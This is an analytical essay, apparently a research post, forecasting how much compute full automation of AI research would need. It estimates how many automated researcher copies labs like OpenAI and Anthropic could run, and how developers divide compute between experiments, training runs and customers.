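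Cotra's forecast, centred on the 2050s, now looks too late mainly because she underestimated software progress, rather than because of that enormous range. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, removing all the anchors except a brain-sized model that plans over hours to days barely changes the result. Cotra expected software to improve about 30% a year, based mainly on a study of image recognition, but it improved about threefold a year. Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this led her and Davidson to expect effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it grew 10.7-fold.

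GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP, 13 orders of magnitude less than a requirement of 10³⁶:

13 / log₁₀ 3.6 ≈ 23 years

13 / log₁₀ 10.7 ≈ 13 years

The same requirement thus gives a date in the early 2040s or the early 2030s, depending only on the growth rate.

### The gap between partial and full automation

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) extended Cotra's method to cover partial automation. Davidson's median estimate is that training AI to do essentially all cognitive tasks would take 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, meaning that experts in 2020 could have done it with that much compute and two to five years to experiment with it. He estimates that AI that could readily do 20% of the tasks, weighted by economic value, would take 10³² FLOP. That is four orders of magnitude less, though he finds a gap of anywhere from one to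 eight plausible.

He admits that his evidence for the gap is thin. GPT-3 took about 300 times the training compute of GPT-2, and he guesses that two more jumps of that size might be enough, or about five orders of magnitude in total. Brain size suggests a smaller gap. A 10% larger brain is associated with about five more IQ points, so a brain ten times as large would add about 120. A model ten times as large might take 100 times the compute to train, or two orders of magnitude.

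The wider the gap, the longer partial automation lasts. At the illustrative growth rate of 12-fold a year in effective compute, a gap of one order of magnitude would take less than a year to cross, four would take 3.7 years, and eight would take more than seven. If the gap is wide, compute growth could easily slow while AI is doing much of the research but still needs people.

*GATE* assumes by default that full automation requires 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, and it uses Cotra's range of 10³³ to 10⁴¹. The model starts with 10% of tasks automated. That share begins to rise about six orders of magnitude below the full-automation requirement, and each tenfold increase in effective compute then adds about 15% of all tasks.

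Epoch AI takes this requirement from Cotra, who assumed 2020 algorithms, but measures software efficiency from the start of 2025. The default therefore ignores software progress between those dates. If software efficiency tripled each year for four years, the requirement would fall 81-fold and full automation would come almost two years earlier. Davidson's figure is close to GATE's but does not independently confirm it, since both are based on Cotra's work.

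### Extending measured trends

The AI Futures Project argued in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) that benchmark results had become better evidence than comparisons with the brain. It extrapolated METR's time horizons to the length of task that an Automated Coder might need to handle. METR's simple extrapolation depends only on the date, so it can't show how a compute slowdown would affect progress. The AI Futures Project related the horizon to effective compute instead, so its forecast date is later if compute grows more slowly.

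A rough version of the calculation shows how this works. Horizons that double every 131 days double 2.8 times a year. If effective compute grows by 1.08 orders of magnitude over the same year, each order of magnitude brings about 2.6 doublings. Suppose that today's best model completes day-long tasks half the time, and that an automated researcher must do the same with tasks that take a working month of 21 days:

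log₂ 21 = 4.4 doublings

4.4 / 2.6 = 1.7 orders of magnitude

If the researcher needs a horizon of a working year, or 250 days, the answer is 3.1. That is far less than the estimates from brain comparisons, but it depends on a guess about the necessary horizon and on tasks with checkable answers. The true figure could be lower, because AI that outperformed people on tasks of every length would have no finite horizon. It could also be much higher if research needs skills that METR's tasks don't test.

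Broader measures of capability have the same problem. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, or about 13 points for each order of magnitude of training compute at the illustrative rates. Bogaart and colleagues report a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, above the earlier trend. At that rate of 13 points, three more orders of magnitude would bring the record to about 213, but nobody knows whether a model with that score could replace a researcher.

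Thomas Kwa's model for METR also links automation to effective compute. With his middle values, 99% automation requires a two-million-fold increase from early 2026, while the extremes of his ranges give anything from a thousandfold to more than ten billionfold.

### The largest training runs now and in 2030

In September 2026, Epoch AI listed the training run for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known. The *New York Times* has since put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Parekh (2026), *AI*. Many such numbers are indirect estimates. For example, Epoch AI labels its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative.

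The largest run doesn't necessarily produce the best model. Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that this figure includes reinforcement learning, though a reply there notes that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more. Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models of its time, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. The best model's effective compute could therefore differ from that of a typical 10²⁷ FLOP run by about an order of magnitude.

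The table takes 10²⁷ FLOP as the starting point and assumes threefold yearly software progress:

| Basis of the estimate | FLOP with late-2026 algorithms | Orders of magnitude above 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's anchors, 2020 algorithms | 4 × 10³³ (10³⁰ to 10³⁸) | 6.6 (3 to 11) |
| Davidson's median, 2020 algorithms | 10³³ | 6.1 |
| GATE's default, early-2025 algorithms | 4 × 10³⁵ (10³² to 10⁴⁰) | 8.5 (5 to 13) |
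| Kwa's model, 99% of AI research tasks | 2 × 10³² (8 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁶) | 5.2 (2 to 9) |
| Time horizon of a month to a year | 5 × 10²⁸ to 10³⁰ | 1.7 to 3.1 |

Projections for 2030 fall well short of most of these figures. Epoch AI's projected thousandfold increase from 2025 would bring the largest run to about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP if Grok 4 is the baseline. If the largest run instead grows fourfold a year from 10²⁷ FLOP, it would reach 3 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030, or 4 × 10²⁸ if growth falls to 1.5-fold a year after 2028. Growth could also slow if developers stop lengthening their training runs, since Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs. Another four years of threefold annual software progress would make each operation 81 times as useful, but that still wouldn't be enough to reach Davidson's median by 2030.

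Davidson's figures look too high for AI research. A 10²⁷ FLOP training run is equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, less than a hundredth of what he thought AI needed to do 20% of cognitive tasks. But Kwa assumed that AI could already do 25–50% of AI research tasks at the start of 2026. If AI can now do at least 20% of them, and Davidson's gap of four orders of magnitude between 20% and full automation applies to research, then full automation needs at most four orders of magnitude more effective compute, instead of six. The range he considers plausible for the gap extends to eight.

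### How long the remaining distance would take

Dividing these distances by the illustrative growth rates converts them into years. Effective compute grows by 1.08 orders of magnitude a year, or by 0.65 once compute growth has slowed to 1.5-fold a year.

| Distance above today's best model | No slowdown | Slowdown after two years | Slowdown now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 orders of magnitude | 1.9 years | 1.9 years | 3.1 years |
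| 3 orders of magnitude | 2.8 years | 3.3 years | 4.6 years |
| 6 orders of magnitude | 5.6 years | 7.9 years | 9.2 years |

Once compute growth slows, each remaining order of magnitude of training compute takes about 18 months instead of 11. If automation is two orders of magnitude away, a slowdown at the end of 2028 would not delay it. The delay would be about six months at three orders of magnitude and more than two years at six.

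Effective compute would have grown by 2.2 orders of magnitude by the end of 2028 and by 4.3 by the end of 2030. If an automated researcher needs less than 2.2 orders of magnitude of growth, automation comes before a slowdown at either date. If it needs more than 4.3, the slowdown comes first. If it needs an amount in between, automation comes first only if the slowdown happens at the later date. The upper end of the time-horizon estimate and Davidson's gap measured from today both fall in this middle range.

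Software progress would probably slow as well. If it fell from threefold to twofold a year along with the drop in compute growth, three orders of magnitude would take 6.3 years instead of 4.6. Any further acceleration from AI's own research would shorten all these times, but the calculation leaves it out.

### Whether there is a single threshold

Stating the requirement as a single number means treating every kind of progress as more training of the same kind. *GATE* acknowledges that this is a simplification, partly because some methods help large models more than small ones. Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one, greatly reduces the compute needed for existing abilities but does less to create new ones. If much of the past software progress was of this kind, the requirement has fallen less since 2020 than we assume in the table.

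Reinforcement learning also complicates the estimate, because its compute counts towards the training total but practising mathematics may do little to help a model choose research directions. It changed the trend that forecasters rely on, too. Time horizons began to lengthen faster around 2024, when developers trained models to reason for longer before answering. Epoch AI points out that researchers had predicted that something like this would be needed, and that it worked once models were large enough. But a forecaster who had extended the earlier trend would still have overestimated the compute required.

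Longer running time can also substitute for training. In GATE, a hundredfold increase in the compute used to run a model can replace a tenfold increase in training compute. The default limit is a 100,000-fold increase in running compute, which is worth 2.5 orders of magnitude of training:

100,000^(1/2) ≈ 316-fold

At the illustrative rates, that is 2.3 years of progress. Today's reasoning models probably already include part of this gain, and longer thinking may not help with tasks where a model can't recognise a good answer. Still, longer thinking means that a range of combinations could meet the requirement, from a very large model that uses little compute per task to a smaller one that uses far more. A company could therefore have its first automated researcher a year or two before it could afford to run many.

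## How many automated researchers the available compute could run

The number of automated researchers a developer could run at once depends on how many chips it has, what share of them it gives to automated research, how many tokens a chip produces, and how many tokens a researcher's work takes:

copies = chips × share for research × tokens per chip per hour / tokens per researcher per hour

A tenth of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have run between about 5,000 and 13 million automated researchers. The range is wide mainly because no AI system does a researcher's whole job yet, so nobody knows how many tokens the job takes or how expensive a model it needs.

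### How many chips each developer has

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. New chips take some months to install, so only 12 million to 16 million were probably running. OpenAI used about 1.7 million, or 10–15% of the chips in operation. Epoch AI gives these estimates for the five leading developers:

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% range |
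|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's figure is one of the more reliable ones because the company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert this capacity to a number of chips, using the mix of chips that Nvidia was selling. A separate estimate from OpenAI's cloud bills gives almost the same result, 1.64 million. The figure for Anthropic relies on a leaked memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, and OpenAI had reasons to make a competitor look small. For DeepMind and Meta, the main uncertainty is how their parent companies divide chips between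 AI development and everything else.

These figures are a year old. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and outside forecasts of its power capacity suggest it quadrupled again in 2026. That would give it about 7 million H100-equivalents now.

### How many tokens a chip produces

A model reads its input all at once and then writes its output one token at a time. Reading is limited by how fast the chip can calculate. Writing is usually limited by how fast the chip can fetch data from memory, because for every new token it has to fetch the model's weights and a stored record of everything the model has read so far. Many agents can share one fetch of the weights, but each agent has a separate record, so a chip can serve fewer agents when each one has a longer record.

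Sevilla modelled this for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, running on racks of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips. In theory, a rack could write over 600,000 tokens a second for short requests. Comparison with 111 real test runs of a closely related model brought this down to 400,000. The world's Blackwell chips made up about 40% of all AI compute sold, or 8 million H100-equivalents, which gives these rates:

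| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Tokens written per second, all Blackwell chips | Per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 2,500 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 750 |
| 128,000 | 0.5 billion | about 60 |

The first row represents ordinary chatbot use, and the other two represent agents. An agent working through a large codebase or a long series of experiments could easily need the longest context, and each chip would then produce a fortieth as much as it does for short requests.

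### How many tokens a researcher's work takes

One way to guess the number of automated researchers is from the speed of human thought. *counting agis* describes an early calculation for GPT-4 in which Davidson treated 10 tokens a second, or 36,000 an hour, as equal to one person.

The other way is to look at what researchers use. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Sevilla estimates that $300 buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7. If OpenAI's prices are similar, $2,400 buys about 40 million tokens a day, or 1.7 million an hour averaged over 24 hours. This is 46 times the first estimate, and those tokens only assist a researcher who still does part of the job. Replacing the researcher might take more tokens, although some of the current use is probably wasteful.

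For comparison, some engineers at Apple may use up to $300 of tokens a day. Meta's employees average about a million output tokens each, but that average includes people who don't write code.

List prices are a poor guide to what this costs OpenAI because they include a profit margin. The chips to write 40 million tokens a day with Kimi K2.6 would cost only about $30 a day at about $2 an hour for an H100-equivalent, roughly what Epoch AI assumes Anthropic paid in 2024. OpenAI's best models probably need much more hardware. The hardware cost of a given amount of work should keep falling, since the computing power a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI.

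At $2,400 a day per researcher, the bill for a thousand researchers comes to about $880 million a year, less than 2% of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. But the amount is growing fast, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, which also values the agents' work at list prices. Six more months at that rate would bring the yearly bill to $56 billion, more than the whole budget, so growth this fast can last only a few more months unless prices fall steeply.

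### The calculation for OpenAI

How much compute to give to automated research is the developer's choice, and 10% is only an illustration. With the middle rate for tokens and the lower estimate of what a researcher needs, the result for the end of 2025 is:

chips for research = 1.7 million × 10% = 170,000 H100-equivalents

tokens per hour = 170,000 × 750 × 3,600 ≈ 460 billion

copies = 460 billion / 36,000 ≈ 13 million

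The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Value used | Alternative | Copies with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chips | 1.7 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 9–16 million |
| Share for automated research | 10% | 1–50% | 1.3–64 million |
| Tokens read per 1,000 written | 25,000 | 128,000 or 8,000 | 1 million or 43 million |
| Hardware per copy | As for Kimi K2.6 | 11–57 times as much | 220,000–1.1 million |
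| Tokens per researcher per hour | 36,000 | 1.7 million | 275,000 |

The alternative hardware figure comes from *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), which estimates that the AI chips produced from 2025 to 2027 could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a fairly efficient open model. On the best models, the same chips would supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. An agent running nonstop works about 4.2 times as many hours as an employee, so those hours would take 33 million to 167 million agents. Each of these agents therefore needs about 11 to 57 times as much hardware as one on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Applying this ratio to Kimi K2.6 is rough, but it and DeepSeek V4 Pro are broadly the same kind of open model.

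The number of tokens each researcher uses affects the result most. In the table, its effect is slightly smaller than the largest hardware effect, but token use could exceed 1.7 million an hour. If the first automated researchers think as slowly as Eth and Davidson accept they might, the work would take thousands of times the lower token estimate. If each copy used as many tokens as OpenAI's researchers do now and needed the more expensive hardware, OpenAI could run 5,000 to 24,000 copies. The lower figure is not far above the 3,000 people it employed in March 2025.

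Li and Bye's world total offers a check on these numbers. If OpenAI had 15% of the chips they count and gave a tenth of those to research, it could run 500,000 to 2.5 million agents on today's best models once all the hardware was in place. They base their estimate on shipments of high-bandwidth memory, which limits production of AI chips, and warn that delays in building data centres could postpone the chips' deployment.

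### Why capacity to run agents has outgrown compute

Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, found that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while compute grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore run almost 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier, mostly because of newer chips. An H100-equivalent counts only 8-bit operations, but agents also depend on memory and on how quickly chips can exchange data. Li adds both to the measure.

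AgentPerf, a benchmark by Artificial Analysis, replays recorded sessions of coding agents to find how many agents a system can run at once at an acceptable speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per chip for Nvidia's GB300 and 1.4 for the older H200. That is a 41-fold difference, though the GB300 performs only about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second. A GB300 rack has over 20 terabytes of fast memory, so it can hold the records of many agents. Nvidia sells both chips and promotes the result. The test used DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the advantage may be smaller for other models.

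Li expects the growth in capacity to slow, because replacing old chips with much better ones raises the average quality of the stock only until most of it is new. Sevilla's model also suggests a slowdown. Memory bandwidth has grown 4.1-fold a year and compute 3.4-fold, so for a model of fixed size, compute eventually becomes the limit, and capacity can then grow only as fast as compute.

### Copies in 2030

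Projecting the calculation to 2030 requires three more assumptions. The first is that OpenAI's compute quadruples in 2026 and then grows 2.6-fold a year, the latest growth rate for the world's stock of AI compute. If it quadrupled every year until 2030, OpenAI would need about 90% of the world's AI chips. The second is that research keeps its 10% share. The third is that the best model always produces 750 tokens a second per H100-equivalent, so better chips and software exactly offset the extra computation that larger models need. In the slowdown case, growth falls to 1.5-fold a year after 2028.

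| Date | OpenAI's H100-equivalents | Copies at 36,000 tokens an hour | Copies at 1.7 million tokens an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 1.7 million | 13 million | 275,000 |
| End of 2026 | 6.8 million | 51 million | 1.1 million |
| End of 2027 | 18 million | 130 million | 2.9 million |
| End of 2030, no slowdown | 310 million | 2.3 billion | 50 million |
| End of 2030, slowdown after 2028 | 100 million | 780 million | 17 million |

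The slowdown reduces the number of copies by two thirds, but OpenAI would still have about 60 times as many as at the end of 2025. The uncertainty about tokens per researcher is more than ten times as large as the effect of the slowdown.

OpenAI could also make up for much of the loss by taking a larger share of the world's chips. In the table, it has about 16% of them in 2030. *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, argues that the two companies can outbid everyone else because they earn more from each chip. With 40% of the world's compute in 2030, OpenAI would have about 250 million H100-equivalents even with the slowdown.

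### Aschenbrenner's 100 million

In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought AGI could arrive as early as 2027. He expected the chips available at that point to run many millions of copies of it, and perhaps the equivalent of 100 million people. He expected the copies to work at more than ten times human speed soon afterwards.

Davidson had started from the chips used to train GPT-4. They could perform about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, and writing one token took about 10¹²:

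3 × 10¹⁸ / 10¹² = 3 million tokens a second

3 million / 10 = 300,000 copies

He expected each new generation to have ten times the parameters and ten times the training data. Each token would then take ten times as much compute, but the training cluster would be a hundred times as powerful, so it could run ten times as many copies.

Aschenbrenner assumed, more optimistically, that better algorithms would keep the compute needed per token from rising as models grew. Under the scaling rule he used, it would otherwise rise with the square root of training compute. He pointed out that GPT-4 cost less to use in 2024 than GPT-3 had at its release. If the compute needed per token stays flat, the number of copies that can run grows as fast as the supply of chips.

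His 100 million is close to the 130 million in the table for the end of 2027. But that figure assumes a copy needs only 10 tokens a second. At the rate OpenAI's researchers now use tokens, the company could run about 3 million copies, or 29 million if it used every chip it had. Even with flat prices per token, the same work costs more when a model reasons for longer before answering, because it uses more tokens.

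### Why copies are not the same as researchers

A developer can use the same chips to run more copies of an automated researcher or to run fewer copies faster. Ten copies can pursue ten ideas at once, but they can't finish a long argument sooner if every step depends on the one before. A copy that runs ten times as fast can, though it still has to wait for its experiments.

Serving fewer users at once gives each of them faster output but lowers a chip's total output, because the chip works most efficiently when many users share each fetch of the model's weights. In the theoretical version of Sevilla's model, a rack is most efficient with about 870 users. With only 87, each user gets tokens 1.4 times as fast, but the rack produces a seventh as many in total. Developers can also gain speed in ways that sacrifice less output, such as having a small model predict several tokens ahead for the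 large one to check. This can triple the speed of token generation when memory is the limit.

A stronger model may also need more hardware per copy. If it needs ten times as much, the developer can run only a tenth as many copies, so the model is worth using only for work where one better researcher is more useful than ten ordinary ones. Choosing which experiments to run may be such work, but watching training runs for errors probably isn't. A developer would therefore probably run a few copies of its best model alongside many copies of weaker ones that need less hardware, and the total number of copies would be a poor measure of how much research they could do.

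Copies working in parallel also duplicate one another's work. Suppose there are 100 equally promising experiments and each copy picks one at random. A hundred copies would cover about 63 of them, and 200 would cover about 87. A thousand would cover nearly all of them, but about 900 of the picks would be repeats. A coordinator could prevent this by assigning the experiments. But copies of one model are more alike than human researchers are, because they have the same training. They tend to have the same preferences and overlook the same ideas, which would be harder to correct.

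At Davidson and Houlden's rate, each doubling of the workforce makes progress 1.2 times as fast. Running 46 times as many copies would then make progress about three times as fast, and losing two thirds of the copies in the slowdown case would reduce the pace by a little over a quarter.

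## How AI developers divide their compute

The number of chips a developer gives to automated research depends on what else it wants to use them for. Developers publish little about how they divide their compute, but leaked accounts, share-offering documents and a disclosure by Anthropic allow rough estimates. OpenAI and Anthropic have used at least half of their compute for research and development (R&D), and most of that R&D compute probably goes to experiments.

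AI developers divide their chips among experiments, final training runs, serving customers and running their own research agents. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a proposal for slowing AI development, also includes chips used to check for misuse and idle chips in its breakdown.

Developers use only part of their compute for research, so experiment compute can keep growing after total compute stops growing. With a fixed total, a developer that uses 20% of its compute for experiments could in principle increase that amount fivefold, while one that already uses 80% could increase it by only a quarter. Experiment compute can also stop growing while the total is still rising, if serving customers takes a growing share.

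### Experiments and final training runs

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that about a tenth of it paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, basic research, generating training data, and unreleased models. Outsiders can't tell how much went to each.

Epoch AI started from press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1 billion on research compute, with the research cost spread over several years in the accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes $2 billion of research compute for 2024. It then estimated what each final run cost. The most expensive was GPT-4.5, and the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for the number of chips, the length of the run and the rental price gives:

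63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

The conclusion holds across these wide ranges. Even at the top of all three, GPT-4.5 would have cost $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the R&D total. The two-year assumption also matters little, since final runs would be 12% of the total if OpenAI spread the research cost over one year and 8% if it spread the cost over three. The spending figures are less certain, because they come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024 and include a projection for the last quarter of the year.

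Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared that spending with the estimated cost of training the models that each company released about three months later. Final training runs accounted for 23% of the spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. Excluding MiniMax's Hailuo video models, whose training cost is especially uncertain, lowers its share to about 12%.

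Companies behind the leaders should need fewer experiments, because they can copy what has worked elsewhere. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to show whether it is right.

All these shares measure spending, and experiments probably get fewer operations per dollar than final runs do. Chips sit idle between experiments and while researchers fix bugs, whereas developers keep them busy during a final run. If OpenAI's other R&D work used its chips half as efficiently as final runs did, final runs would have taken about 18% of the operations but only 10% of the money.

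Final training runs use a small share of compute, so a developer that was short of it would free up little for experiments by cancelling them, and would have no new model to sell. To get many more chips for experiments, it would have to divert them from serving customers.

### Research and customers

The next table compares R&D compute with inference compute for customers. The 2025 figures for Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai come from Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending.

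| Developer and period | R&D compute | Compute for customers | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $9 billion | about $7 billion | about 55% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | about $6 billion | under $3 billion | about two thirds |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
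| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The two Chinese companies' figures come from their public accounts, but Epoch AI had to infer Anthropic's 2025 figures from press reports. It treated the $4.1 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent on training its models as all of its spending on R&D compute. Anthropic also reportedly kept 40% of its $4.5 billion revenue after the cost of providing its services, which implies that those services cost $2.7 billion. Epoch AI counted all of that as spending on inference compute, though some may have gone to other things.

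According to Kanchwala's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*, Anthropic's share-offering documents show that the company spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025. That is 8% more than the sum of Epoch AI's two figures, which supports Epoch AI's total but is not evidence for how it divides that total.

The same documents show that Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of this went to R&D and an estimated less than a third to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). If nearly all the rest was R&D, Anthropic spent more on R&D compute in those six months than in all of 2025. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's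 acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that such growth accounts for much of the company's faster progress.

Anthropic could give research a larger share of its compute because it earned far more from each chip that served customers. Serving customers cost 60 cents per dollar of revenue in 2025 and less than 19 cents in the first half of 2026. Parekh calculates that total compute spending fell from $2.51 per dollar of revenue in early 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026.

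Growth in a company's total compute can be a poor guide to growth in its research compute. OpenAI's compute spending rose 2.4-fold from 2024 to 2025, but a projection cited by Epoch AI has its R&D compute spending rising only 1.8-fold, from about $5 billion to $9 billion, which implies that R&D's share fell. Epoch AI separately describes OpenAI's 2025 compute as split roughly evenly between R&D and inference.

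### Models served through cloud partners

Some chips that serve customers are hard to move to research. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models on their own platforms, and Epoch AI notes that developers may not control the chips involved. Anthropic pays for these chips, so its figures probably include them.

Anthropic paid its cloud partners $360 million in 2025 as their share of sales. From this, Epoch AI estimates that the partners sold about $1 billion of access to Anthropic's models, or more than a fifth of the company's revenue. Since customers used less than half of Anthropic's compute, these sales took roughly 10% of it. If 40% of the compute served customers, subtracting these sales leaves only about 30% that may have been available to move to other uses.

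OpenAI's figures probably leave out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch AI thinks these might equal as much as 25% of OpenAI's own compute. Counting that many would lower the R&D share for 2025 from about 55% to 44%, but it wouldn't change how many chips OpenAI could use for experiments.

### One week at Anthropic

None of these accounts separates research done by people from research done by AI. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, gives a figure for this. Anthropic chose to track compute partly because it is one of the easiest inputs to verify, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026).

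EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research used about 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute from 13 to 20 July, and safety work about 6%. If R&D used two thirds of the company's compute that week, AI-driven research used about 8% of the total, close to the 10% calculated for OpenAI in the previous section. But AI-driven research also needs compute for its experiments, so the agents themselves may have used less than that.

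Anthropic also measured how much of the research work AI does. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and internal messages and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Its model Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's role in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

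By this measure, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, compared with less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. Claude both investigated the work and rated it, so an error in how it judges its own contribution could affect the whole result.

AI may therefore lead a larger share of the work than of the compute. If Claude's 26% share of the work also applied in July, and both figures cover the same kind of work, AI-led work used only about 40% as much compute per unit of work as other work did. People may still lead the experiments and training runs that use the most compute. The gap was probably smaller, because Claude's share was rising quickly and would have been lower in July.

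A single week is also a small sample, since one large training run could change the shares considerably. The 6% for safety is a poor measure of how much safety work Anthropic does, because that work usually needs less compute than training a leading model. Some compute also goes to supervising the agents. In August, Anthropic's automated monitoring covered more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about 0.002% of them.

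### Moving a tenth of the compute to experiments

Suppose a developer's total compute stops growing, and it moves a tenth of the total from customers to experiments. The starting shares here are illustrative, with R&D and customers dividing the compute roughly as they did at Anthropic in early 2026:

| Use | Share before | Share after | Change in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 50% | 60% | +20% |
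| Final training runs | 10% | 10% | none |
| Research agents | 10% | 10% | none |
| Serving customers | 30% | 20% | −33% |

The developer gets 20% more experiment compute, but only once. If its compute had previously grown 2.6-fold a year, like the world's stock, growth would have brought the same gain in:

log 1.2 / log 2.6 = 0.19 years, or about ten weeks

Another 20% increase would take 12% of the total and leave customers with 8%. A third increase would take more than 14%, which exceeds the 8% left. The developer could therefore replace about twenty weeks of growth this way before it had almost no chips left to earn money with.

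Moving chips away from serving customers can lose a developer more revenue than the chips cost. Doubling Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026 gives yearly revenue of about $33 billion and a compute bill of about $18 billion. If revenue falls in proportion to the compute that serves customers, a developer with those finances loses $11 billion a year by moving chips that cost $1.8 billion. Its compute bill stays the same if, like Anthropic, it has long contracts for the chips. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time.

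The actual loss could be smaller if the developer first cut off its least profitable users or raised prices, or larger if customers who hit usage limits left for a competitor. Developers already shift some compute in ways that lose less revenue. For example, Anthropic schedules training around the hours when customers are busiest, according to a source quoted by Axios, so it may have few idle chips left to use at night.

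Whether a developer should move chips from serving customers to running experiments depends on why compute has stopped growing. If more chips are available, the developer should keep its customers, because the $11 billion in revenue it would lose could rent about six times as many chips as it would move. If chips are unavailable at any reasonable price, taking them from customers may be the only quick way to run more experiments. If investors have stopped lending, losing that revenue makes the shortage of money worse.

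A slowdown would more likely reduce growth than end it. Suppose growth in total compute falls from 2.6-fold to 1.5-fold a year, and the developer wants its experiment compute to keep growing at the old rate:

required growth in the experiment share = 2.6 / 1.5 = 1.73-fold a year

time for the share to rise from 50% to 80% = log 1.6 / log 1.73 ≈ 0.86 years

At 80%, no chips would be left for customers, and the developer would have delayed the slowdown in experiment compute by about ten months. That delay could matter a lot if full automation were less than a year away, but very little if it were five years away.

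Larsen and Dean propose moving compute in the other direction. They roughly estimate that limiting research that makes AI more capable to 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In their example of how a company might divide its compute, such research uses about 66%, so the limit would cut it 4.4-fold. That equals about a year and a half of compute growth at 2.6-fold a year. Even a very large transfer is therefore equivalent to only a year or two of growth.

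Customer demand could also make a slowdown in compute growth worse for research. If a developer's total compute grows 1.5-fold in a year while the share used to serve customers rises from 30% to 50%, R&D compute grows by only 7%. A developer might accept this if it needed the revenue to pay for its chips.

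## Whether more research labour can make up for scarce experiment compute

Moving chips between uses can postpone a shortage of experiment compute by a year or two at most. After that, a developer would have to get more out of each experiment, which takes research labour that automated researchers could supply in large quantities. How much this would help depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experiment compute. The main estimates for AI companies are about zero, which means extra labour is useless without extra compute, and about 2.6, which means enough labour could replace compute.

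### The ceiling on the speedup

Both sides usually argue in terms of a production function, a formula for how much output a mix of inputs yields. This one has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

Y = [a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

σ = 1 / (1 − ρ)

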